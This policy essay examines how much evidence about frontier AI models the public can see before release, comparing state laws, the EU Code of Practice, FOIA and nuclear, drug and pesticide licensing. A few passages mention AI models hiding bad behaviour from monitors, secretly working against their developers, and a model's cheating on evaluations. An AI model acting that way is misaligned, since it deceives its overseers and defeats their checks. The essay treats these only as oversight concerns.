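| Safeguards and terms | Ask who gets access and when the company would withdraw it | Find a method of attack the testers left out | Try to defeat the safeguards |
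| Training plans | Ask who can stop the run and how quickly | Check the forecast against data from smaller models | Inspect the containment, saved copies and logs |

Some claims about a model take more access to check than others. For its June evaluation, METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final version, a version without some of its safeguards, and the model's unedited step-by-step reasoning. That access is enough to test many claims about capability. But METR also worried that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors, and it thought ordinary testing before release could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

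OpenAI has begun to give a few outside groups some of that deeper access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a November 2026 agreement for six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. The first question requires training data and the second internal records, so an outsider could not answer either by using the released model. The hospital group could still ask the authority to have such a team search those records for attempts to enter medical systems, and to report how many it found and how it searched.

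## How much of that is published, and why is the rest withheld?

Developers already write down most of what the hospital group would ask for. Those that follow the EU's code of practice send it to the European Commission. US state laws require developers to publish a much shorter account, which can appear on the day of release.

### Release-day reports in three states

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A developer can publish the required information in a system card instead of a separate report.

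The law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be. A developer could arguably cover everything on the list by writing that it assessed whether the model could attack computer networks, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, that an outside firm ran some of the tests, and that senior staff reviewed the results. The hospital group still wouldn't know how many attempts the model got, what tools it had, or whether its safeguards were on. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague summary can be accurate. Developers can publish far more, as Anthropic did in its risk report of August 2026, but outsiders can't count on getting that detail.

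According to the text in AGORA, a developer may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

Under SB 53, a developer has to explain its redactions, but not why it left a fact out of the summary in the first place. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would be stricter here, because companies would have to identify and briefly justify "redactions or omissions". But it would be looser than SB 53 in letting companies withhold confidential business information, a much broader category, as well as trade secrets.

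New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), follows California's rules on timing and redaction almost word for word. It also exempts developers' incident reports and their assessments of internal use from the state's freedom-of-information law.

New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, including further publication requirements. The office might try to make developers publish their reports 30 days before release. But the examples in the Act are more modest, such as information after an incident, and a developer would probably argue that the office cannot override a statute that allows publication "concurrently with" release.

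In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on the developer's premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy.

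The audit covers whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework, so a company with a very lax threshold could pass every year. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public and others to judge. The comparison is a little generous, since investors can normally read about a company before they buy its shares, while people whom a model might harm may first read about it when it is already in use.

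The safety framework is the only document that people could comment on in good time, since it applies to models the company has not yet built. All three states require large developers to publish it, though Illinois only from 2028. But a developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could raise a threshold and release a model before publishing either.

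Each of these laws also requires the transparency report to give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer doesn't have to reply. None of the laws has anything closer to a comment procedure. If a report is useless, the hospital group cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law. It would have to persuade the state's attorney general to seek a penalty, which can reach $1 million for a first violation.

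### The full report in Brussels

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk.

Under that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer writes a "Model Report" for the Commission's AI Office. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The report must include:

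- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with humans
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
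- a high-level account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months

This is close to the hospital group's list of questions. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But the developer can wait to send it until the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must first send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding, and the office may not see the evaluation results until three weeks after release.

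The public gets much less. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for the summary, and in practice the developer is the first to decide whether one is necessary.

| Rules | What the public gets | When | What the developer may remove | Who gets the full version |
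|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Before or at release | Trade secrets; information that would harm the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | The developer keeps it |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | Before or at release | The same | The developer keeps it |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each yearly audit | Before or at release; audits within 30 days of the developer receiving them | The same | The auditor |
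| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the Model Report, where necessary for systemic risk | No deadline | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards or security | The AI Office, at release or up to 15 business days later |

None of these rules guarantees the public any time with the evidence before release. After release, the Code does require developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The evaluators may publish what they find, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Their findings could support a request that the Commission restrict or recall the model, but people will already be using it by then.

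### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford researchers have scored AI developers' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores each company out of 100 on indicators ranging from the data used in training to how the company monitors people's use of the model. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The twelve companies other than IBM averaged about 35.

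Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) draws on reports that seven companies submitted on their own models and reports that the researchers compiled for six others, including Anthropic. A company that doesn't take part can lose points for information it would have been willing to share, although someone preparing a comment would have had the same trouble finding that information.

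The drop of 18 points exaggerates the change. In 2025 the researchers revised their indicators for the first time and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which is probably too much for the new indicators alone to explain.

The index is also only a rough guide to what a commenter can learn. It covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind the frontier of late 2026, and a high total doesn't show whether the company published in time. The researchers found companies most secretive about their training data and computing power. The hospital group could comment without most of the training data, but it would have much more difficulty without an account of how the company tested the safeguards.

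Business customers may have more influence than the public over what AI companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models. A bank can refuse to buy a model until it gets answers, but a worried hospital that isn't a customer doesn't have that leverage.

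### What each reason for secrecy covers

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's training methods and exact data mix fit this definition well, and a technique for getting a model to perform better on tests might too. It is much harder to see how a competitor could build a better model from the list of risks the company considered, the number of test attempts, or the rules on who gets access. A poor safety score could cost the company sales, but that would be because customers had learned something about the product, which is a weak reason to withhold the score from the people deciding whether the product is safe.

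The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding a working jailbreak, the missing step in making a pathogen, or a description of what the company's monitoring overlooks. It does not usually justify withholding how often the safeguards failed. A criminal who reads that testers got past them in 3 of 200 attempts doesn't learn how they did it. A breakdown by type of attack is a harder case because it would show criminals where to start. Many such details become safe to publish once the company has fixed the problem, so the risk often justifies only a delay.

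Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the questions during training. This is a good reason to withhold questions and answers still in use, but not scoring rules or sample sizes, because a model can't pass a test by memorising those. A developer could publish some questions after retiring them.

A small sample would reliably catch only frequent mistakes, though. The AI Office gets five examples under the Code. If the testers had scored a tenth of the answers wrongly, five random examples would include at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. It would take 29 examples to reach 95%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but the public gets none under the Code.

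Classified methods are mainly the government's concern. A test based on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers could reveal how the agency found out. That risk can justify withholding the test and perhaps the exact pass mark, but not a developer's own tests or the fact that officials reviewed a model. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem with what the Code calls proxy evaluations, which use stand-in tasks to measure similar skills without the classified content. Their results would be safer to publish.

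Developers also have a reason they are less likely to state publicly, which is that a frank risk assessment could help the victims of a later attack prove that the company had known about the danger. This reason could apply to almost anything embarrassing, including dissent reports. The three state laws and the Code don't list legal exposure as a ground for removing information, but a company's lawyers can keep a damaging fact out of the summary when it is first written.

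Legislators could respond by barring plaintiffs from using published assessments in court. That might make companies more candid, but it would also take evidence away from people the model had harmed. A less harmful option would be to require companies to publish particular facts, such as the number of attempts and the failure rate, so that their lawyers had less discretion over what to leave out.

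### What a freedom-of-information request would produce

When a developer gives its evidence to a federal agency, anyone can ask for it under FOIA. Three of FOIA's nine exemptions are especially likely to matter for frontier models.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The NSA's threshold for covered models presumably falls under it. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a mistake or restrain competition. A judge can examine a document in private to check whether it was properly classified, but courts usually defer to an agency that plausibly explains the harm disclosure would cause.

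Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 protects information about the NSA's activities whether or not it is classified, so declassifying the threshold might not get it released. The Export Control Reform Act protects export licence applications unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release would be in the national interest. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for Fable 5, the public would probably not have seen the application.

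Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the data released because the shops had not shown that its release was likely to cause them substantial competitive harm, the test courts had used since 1974.

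The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justice Breyer and two colleagues would still have required genuine harm.

The ruling makes it easy for a developer to protect its evaluation results by not publishing them and giving them to the agency under a confidentiality agreement. If it publishes a score in a system card, the score is no longer confidential, so a cautious company has a reason to publish less. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold information only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, but courts have disagreed about how much that requires for commercial information. EU law on access to documents is more favorable to disclosure, because an overriding public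 interest can outweigh commercial interests.

Exemption 4 should be a weaker basis for withholding results from tests that the government runs itself. If CAISI gives a model 40 tasks and records the scores, it has generated those scores rather than obtained them from the developer. CAISI could still withhold the parts that reveal information the developer supplied, or rely on another exemption. But requests for CAISI's own results seem the most likely to succeed.

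An official who sympathises with the hospital group may be barred by law from releasing information to it. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not forbid them to release it. However, the Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose a wide range of business information without legal authority, and those who do can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A company can also sue to stop a planned release. Congress could remove the obstacle by authorising the agency in an AI law to publish specified results.

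A request will also fail if the agency has no document to release. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), critics of a federally funded diabetes study wanted its raw data. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records, because the government had not obtained them from the researchers, though it had the right to. If officials inspect a model's logs at the developer's office and leave without copies, FOIA would not cover those logs either.

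Even a successful request may come too late. An agency has 20 working days to respond and often takes much longer. Under the June executive order, the government's early access to a model lasts at most 30 days. A request sent on the first day would not be due an answer for about four weeks, and the sender would have to know that the review had begun.

### Publishing the decision without the test

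FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. De Mooy's proposal to keep the tests secret but publish the rules, outcomes and reasons follows similar reasoning.

For the hospital group's model, the government might publish a notice like this. The review ran from March 2 to March 27 and covered attacks on computer networks. The model broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks with its safeguards off and none with them on. Officials approved release only to vetted customers because they had not tested whether the safeguards would hold up under open access.

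The hospital group would learn quite a lot from this, while a criminal would learn very little. By the same calculation as before, forty tests without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 7%, so the group could argue that the result doesn't show that the safeguards are reliable. Its IT staff could ask whether any of the simulated networks included remotely maintained scanners. They could also object if the company later opened the model to everyone without new tests.

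But the group could not tell whether the tests were any good. Perhaps the 40 networks were nearly identical, or nobody had tried very hard to get around the safeguards. To find out, a specialist would have to read the full file, possibly in a reading room or under a protective order. De Mooy's reply to the argument for secrecy is therefore strong when applied to the decision and its stated reasons, but much weaker when applied to the quality of the evidence behind them.

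The written reasons could also be uninformative. In June, Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards on Mythos 5 appropriate, and an official could give a sentence like that as the rationale for every review. The notice about the hospital group's model is useful mainly because it includes numbers and discloses what officials didn't test. A rule on written reasons would have to require both.

Sometimes even the outcome could be sensitive. If officials restrict a model that people are already using and mention a jailbreak, attackers will start looking for it. The government could announce the restriction at once and explain it after the company has fixed the flaw. Similarly, it could publish a classified threshold when it adopts a new one. Outsiders could then check whether officials had applied the old threshold consistently, though too late to affect those decisions.

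The outcome and reasons would come only after the review, too late to help people comment on the model under review, though they could inform comments on the next one. To comment on the current model, people would need a notice when its review began. A developer could fairly object that this notice would reveal its launch plans to competitors. But that commercial interest lasts only until the launch, and the notice could name the capability under review without giving the model's features or planned release date.

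## How do other licensing systems give the public technical information?

When a company applies to build a nuclear reactor in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announces the application, publishes most of it and invites objections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally won't confirm that a company has applied to sell a new drug, but it sometimes posts its own reviewers' doubts online before deciding whether to approve the drug. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, cites both medicines and nuclear energy as precedents for vetting frontier models before release, and wants the evaluations to be as transparent "as practicable". He also cites cars, although US carmakers certify their own vehicles.

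### Reactors in Texas

In March 2025 Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied to build four nuclear reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. Anyone could download public versions of its preliminary safety analysis and environmental report. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Long Mott Energy, LLC.; Long Mott Generating Station; Construction Permit Application* (2025), people whose interests the project might affect had 60 days from June 10 to ask for a hearing.

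People who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor normally have standing to seek a hearing on its licence, but they must also submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the application. Under the rules summarised in *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024), the objection must be material to the licence, show a genuine dispute about the law or the facts, and be supported by facts or expert opinion. A resident who wrote only that the reactors might flood would be refused a hearing, but one who showed that the company's flood calculation left out a recent hurricane might get one.

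*Beyond Nuclear* was about Holtec, a company that wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in New Mexico. Environmental groups and the oil company Fasken submitted many contentions. A licensing board, the NRC's panel of administrative judges, found them all inadmissible, so there was no hearing. The court let the board's decision stand.

The NRC also has a procedure for showing objectors some of the documents it keeps from the public. For Long Mott, it had four steps:

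1. Within 10 days of the notice, the person had to write to the NRC, describe the interest at stake and explain why the public versions were not enough.
2. Within 10 days of receiving the letter, NRC staff had to decide whether the person was likely to have standing and had a legitimate need for the documents.
3. If the staff agreed, the person might have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept a protective order, which limits who may see the documents and what they may do with them.
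4. The person then had at least 25 days to file objections based on what they had read.

If NRC staff refused a request for information, the person who made it could challenge the refusal within five days. The company also had five days to challenge a decision to grant a request if disclosure would harm the company. The NRC is stricter about plant security plans and checks the background of anyone who wants to read them.

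The ten-day deadline is the biggest obstacle, because in that time an objector has to hear about the project, read a long application and explain why documents they haven't seen would matter. Under a similar deadline for an AI model, the hospital group would need a lawyer and a specialist ready before the notice came out.

San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local environmental group, made some progress in the Long Mott case. It asked for a hearing on the last permitted day and filed a supplement containing sensitive information two weeks later. The board ruled on both on January 22, 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice Regarding Issuance of Decision on Intervention Petition Supplement* (2026). It published its ruling on the hearing request, but apparently not the one on the supplement. Protective orders let one objector test the secret evidence, but they have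 the drawback that everyone else must trust that objector to have done it well.

The board let the group intervene because of its financial objection, according to ExchangeMonitor's *San Antonio Waterkeeper group allowed to intervene in Texas SMR case* (2026). In a later session, transcribed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the parties disputed whether a federal award covered at least half the construction costs. By August the group had petitioned the Commission itself for review, according to Long Mott Energy's *Answer Opposing San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper's Petition for Discretionary Review* (2026).

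An earlier challenge, to a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, also succeeded. In 2012 a licensing board blocked the reactor's licence because the French utility EDF owned all of the applicant company, and US law bars foreign ownership of reactors. Opponents had raised this point, though the NRC's own staff had reached the same view by then. In both cases the objectors needed little physics because they could rely on a clear legal test and on documents about who owned or funded the project.

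Objectors can also improve an application without winning. If they show that it lacks a required analysis, the company can defeat the objection by supplying the analysis.

### Earlier hearings with fewer documents

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to streamline its hearings and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Hearings had generally waited for NRC staff to finish their technical review, and cases often took years. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (March 2026), the agency proposed to start each hearing as soon as practicable after a board admitted an objection. It also proposed to require organisations to have a lawyer, because it thought non-lawyers had filed too many confused or impermissible documents, and to require objectors to argue the merits of their case at the outset.

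The NRC took comments for 30 days and later dropped these last two ideas, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The final rule applies to cases announced on or after December 3, 2026. The agency expects most of them to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest less than six.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation" (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). This is partly true, since the tests for standing and for an admissible objection have hardly changed. But the agency's general counsel promised that a hearing would never be the slowest part of licensing (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026), and objectors will bear some of the burden of the faster schedule.

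Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff no longer have to give hearing participants a file of relevant documents, and a hearing may now end before the staff finish their safety evaluation. Participants can still raise a new objection when the evaluation comes out, but after a set date they must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record. In return, they can make their case while the company can still change the design fairly cheaply.

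The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on certain licences even when nobody objects. The Commission used to hold these hearings at the end of a review to check its staff's work, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commission moved them to the early stages, when it thinks public input is most informative. The Commission will have much less staff work to check at that point.

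### Two days with the FDA's briefing papers

Drug companies give the FDA far more evidence than they publish, including data on individual patients in their trials. The public sees a substantial part of it before the decision only if the FDA takes the drug to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. The FDA normally posts briefing papers two full business days before the meeting. They contain the company's case for the drug and the FDA reviewers' analysis, with trade secrets removed. The committee discusses the drug in public and usually votes. Members of the public can also speak, for at least an hour in total if enough of them want to.

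A cardiologist who already knows the trial may need only two days with the papers to spot a strange choice of statistics. A patient group without an expert can do little with the papers, but it can tell the FDA advisory committee what living with the disease is like. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* describes an analysis of 1,481 public statements at meetings from 2015 to 2023. Patients and their families accounted for 48%, and most speakers supported approval.

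People who will suffer a drug's rare side effects years later don't know it yet, so they don't come to the approval meeting. A hearing on a frontier model could just as easily underrepresent people who might be harmed later if most of the speakers were customers who had tried an early version.

The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes, but it usually does. In a study of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, 88% of its actions matched the committee's vote (Wonder (2023), *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA*). An earlier study of 376 votes from 2008 to 2015 found 78% agreement (BioWorld, *FDA to advisory committees*). In that study, the FDA was stricter than the committee after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones (MedCity News, *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019)).

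These figures don't show how often a committee changed the FDA's decision. The FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee and what to ask about them, and the committee and the agency may agree because they interpreted the same trial the same way.

The FDA rarely approves a drug after its advisory committee votes against it. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports only six cases from 2017 to 2022. The best-known example is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The briefing papers for the committee's meeting in November 2020 included a long dissent by an FDA statistician, and almost no one on the committee thought the trials showed that the drug worked. The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 because the drug cleared a protein from the brain, but the agency had not asked the committee to vote on that ground.

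Three committee members resigned. Publishing the dissent did not prevent the approval, but doctors and insurers could see how weak the evidence was. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

The FDA now consults its advisory committees much less than it used to. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs.

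The FDA has also begun publishing many of its rejection letters, with confidential passages removed. The letters help outsiders judge the agency's standards and may inform comments on the next drug. But they come after the decision and give outside experts no chance to ask questions.

### Safety data as a condition of the licence

When a company applies to register a pesticide with a new active ingredient, the EPA publishes a notice and takes comments for 30 days. It usually takes comments again on its risk assessment and proposed decision. But the law doesn't require it to make the company's safety data available until 30 days after registration, so commenters often have to rely on the agency's account of studies they can't read. People who later request the data must declare that they are not acting for a company that sells pesticides abroad, because a rival could use the data to get a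 licence in another country.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto argued that publishing its data took its property without compensation. The Supreme Court agreed that such data could be property. But companies that submitted data after Congress changed the disclosure rules in 1978 had no claim, because they knew the terms when they applied. Only companies that submitted data between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed secrecy, might be entitled to compensation.

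Congress could do the same for AI by passing a licensing law that lists the test results the authority will publish. Developers would then know before they applied which results would become public. Published results would be much more useful to a commenter than a freedom-of-information request.

The EPA normally has 90 days to review a company's plans for a new industrial chemical before manufacture starts. The company can claim the chemical's exact identity as a secret, and the public notice then gives only a generic name. The law generally doesn't let companies keep health and safety studies confidential, but a toxicology study is much less useful to readers who don't know which chemical it covers. Since 2016 companies have had to justify most secrecy claims, which normally expire after ten years unless renewed. Doctors and nurses can get a chemical's secret identity if they need it to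 treat a patient, normally under a confidentiality agreement.

Even a heavily redacted document can be enough for a useful objection. In 2022 the EPA allowed Chevron to make fuels from waste plastic at its refinery in Pascagoula, Mississippi. Journalists obtained the order and reported in 2023 that the agency's assessment had put the lifetime cancer risk from one fuel's air pollution at one in four. The agency said its assumptions had overstated the risk. The chemical's name was secret, but the refinery's neighbours could understand the risk without it. A group of them sued, and in September 2024 the EPA told the court it planned to withdraw the approval and reconsider it.

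### From a reading room to early publication

Europe's biggest dispute over secret safety data concerned the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, a few months after a World Health Organization agency had called it probably carcinogenic. EFSA had relied partly on unpublished company studies. In 2016 the manufacturers opened a reading room in Brussels for several weeks, where visitors could read 71 studies but not copy them. Visitors could check whether EFSA had reported a study's findings accurately, but they would have found it very hard to reanalyse tables of tumours in hundreds of mice from notes.

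Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the cancer studies on glyphosate and received the raw data without the descriptions of the methods. Christopher Portier, a retired US government statistician whom lawyers suing Monsanto were paying, reanalysed the data. In 2017 he told the European Commission that regulators had missed eight significant increases in tumours. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency replied that glyphosate had not caused them. The raw data had allowed Portier to make a specific challenge that the agencies had to answer, but EU governments still renewed glyphosate's approval that year.

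In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusal to also release the studies' methods. The court treated the studies as information about emissions into the environment, so commercial secrecy did not protect them.

More than a million people had meanwhile signed a petition that asked, among other things, for pesticide approvals to rest on published studies. The EU responded with Regulation 2019/1381, which since March 2021 has covered pesticides, genetically modified food and other products that EFSA assesses. It gives the public information at several stages:

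- A company must notify EFSA of each relevant study when it commissions it. If it fails to do so without a good reason, EFSA can delay its assessment by months.
- When a company wants to renew an approval, EFSA consults the public on the studies it plans to do.
- Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it publishes the studies. The company can ask it to withhold only items on a short list, such as the manufacturing process, and must show that disclosure would cause significant harm.
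- The public then usually has three weeks to say whether other relevant data exist.

In exceptional disputes the Commission can also order its own study to check the evidence.

Advance notification might be the most useful of these rules for AI. If developers had to register each planned evaluation, outsiders could find out whether a company had left an alarming one out of its system card. If developers also had to consult the public on planned tests, the hospital group could ask for a scenario with remotely maintained scanners before testing began. A developer could describe the kind of attack it meant to test without revealing the test questions.

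After the European Food Safety Authority gives its opinion on a genetically modified crop, the public has 30 days to comment to the European Commission. The Aarhus Convention originally left it largely to each country whether to apply its public participation rules (Article 6) to genetically modified organisms. A 2005 amendment, which took effect only in April 2025 after enough countries had ratified it, requires governments to inform and involve the public before they allow such an organism's release or sale. Under the amendment, governments can't keep certain information secret, including the intended uses, the monitoring and emergency plans, and the environmental risk assessment.

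The public's comments on genetically modified crops in the EU rarely decide the outcome. National governments vote on each application but usually fail to reach the required majority, and the European Commission then generally approves the crop. Much of the technical evidence is public, so the obstacle to public influence is political.

### Who pays for the experts

Access to a licensing file is of little use to people who can't afford an expert to interpret it. Since the early 1990s, Congress has barred the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying objectors' expenses. Canada's nuclear regulator pays some of these expenses through a programme funded by the companies it regulates.

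The EPA gives community groups near the worst toxic waste sites an initial grant of up to $50,000 to hire an independent technical adviser. California's utilities regulator makes companies reimburse groups that contributed substantially to a decision. This rewards useful work, but the group has to find the money first and may not get it back. A grant in advance is better for a group without savings, although it gives the regulator some power to choose which of its critics get funding.

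For a frontier model, $50,000 might pay a specialist to read a safety case for a few weeks. It probably wouldn't pay for a serious new set of evaluations, so the adviser would depend heavily on the developer's existing tests. Here too, a protective order might let an adviser who has read the secret file tell the hospital group that the safeguards look weak, but not why. The group would then have to decide whether to object without knowing the reasons. It would help if the order let the adviser publish a summary after the regulator had checked it for dangerous details.

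A standing committee of independent experts can also read the file on the public's behalf. The IBM Center for The Business of Government says such committees lend credibility to an agency's decisions when they deliberate in public. The NRC has had such a committee since the 1950s, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reports on applications such as Long Mott's.

In November 2026 the NRC moved to limit the committee's work to what the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals. This limit is a reasonable way to save effort on familiar reactor designs, but it would exclude very few frontier model releases, since almost every one raises something new.

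Expert committees mostly answer the questions the agency puts to them, as the Aduhelm case showed. If a frontier AI authority set up such a committee, it could let the public propose questions and have the committee explain why it rejected any of them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Outsiders can check a drug trial partly because much of the method is fixed before the results are known. The company names its main outcome in advance, and a critic can object if it later emphasises a different one. Pesticide laboratories follow international test guidelines that specify details such as the number of animals. AI evaluators have not agreed on comparable rules. Someone who disagreed with how METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating couldn't show that METR had broken a rule, and would have to argue about what the rule should be.

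Comments are harder to write when an authority has no settled methods, but they are also more worthwhile, because the authority has less reason to think that its own staff have thought of everything. Experts can still disagree when methods are settled. The agencies and Portier reached opposite conclusions from the same mouse studies.

The difference in speed is more serious. Sexton points out that developers release frontier models on a timescale of months, whereas agencies such as the FDA can take years to act.

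| Decision | Time for the public to respond | Usual length of the review |
|---|---|---|
| New reactor in the US | 60 days to request a hearing | Up to 18 months under the 2025 order |
| New drug in the US, with a committee | Two business days between the briefing papers and the meeting | About 8 to 12 months |
| New pesticide ingredient in the US | 30 days on the application, and usually 30 on the proposed decision | About two years |
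| New industrial chemical in the US | Usually 30 days | 90 days, or more if the EPA extends it |
| Pesticide or modified crop in the EU | Usually three weeks on the studies, with later rounds | Often several years |
| Frontier model under the June 2026 order | None | Up to 30 days of early access |

The NRC's procedure for sensitive documents would take longer than those 30 days. It gives an objector 10 days to request the documents, the staff 10 days to decide, and the objector another 25 days to write an objection, for a total of 45 days if nobody runs late. For Long Mott, 226 days passed between the hearing notice and the ruling that admitted the Waterkeeper group.

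Public access doesn't require long reviews, though. The FDA is trying to review some high-priority drugs in one or two months, under a voucher programme it started in 2025. Drug regulators also get involved before a product is finished. The FDA's process runs from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after approval. Mark and Scher like this feature because it would involve an AI regulator at each stage of development. The public could also comment at each stage if it got some of the evidence then.

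Drugs and nuclear reactors change slowly after approval. A drug company needs the FDA's agreement before it significantly changes a medicine's formula, and a reactor owner needs a licence amendment for important changes, which gives objectors another chance to ask for a hearing. But an AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools within days, so a commenter could spend a month studying test results for a version that customers no longer use.

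Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a medical device that contains AI together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer describes what it intends to change and how it will test the result, and then needs no new approval for changes within the plan. An authority could license a frontier model in the same way and take public comments on the plan. This wouldn't work for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't control what other people change.

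People near Long Mott could claim standing because of where they lived. An AI law that copied the NRC's rules couldn't rely on location for a model available online, so it would need some other way to decide who gets a hearing and access to protected documents. It might give priority to hospitals, utilities and others whose systems an attacker could plausibly target. The pesticide rules avoid this problem by letting anyone comment, but they don't give commenters the company's studies until after the decision.

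## What happened when the public was heard on permits for AI data centres?

Developers train and run frontier models in data centres, which need land, water and a great deal of electricity. Local and state authorities decide on land, water, power and pollution, often after a public hearing, so people who have no say over a model may still be able to object to noise, smog or water use from the data centre that houses it. These authorities do not decide whether the model is safe.

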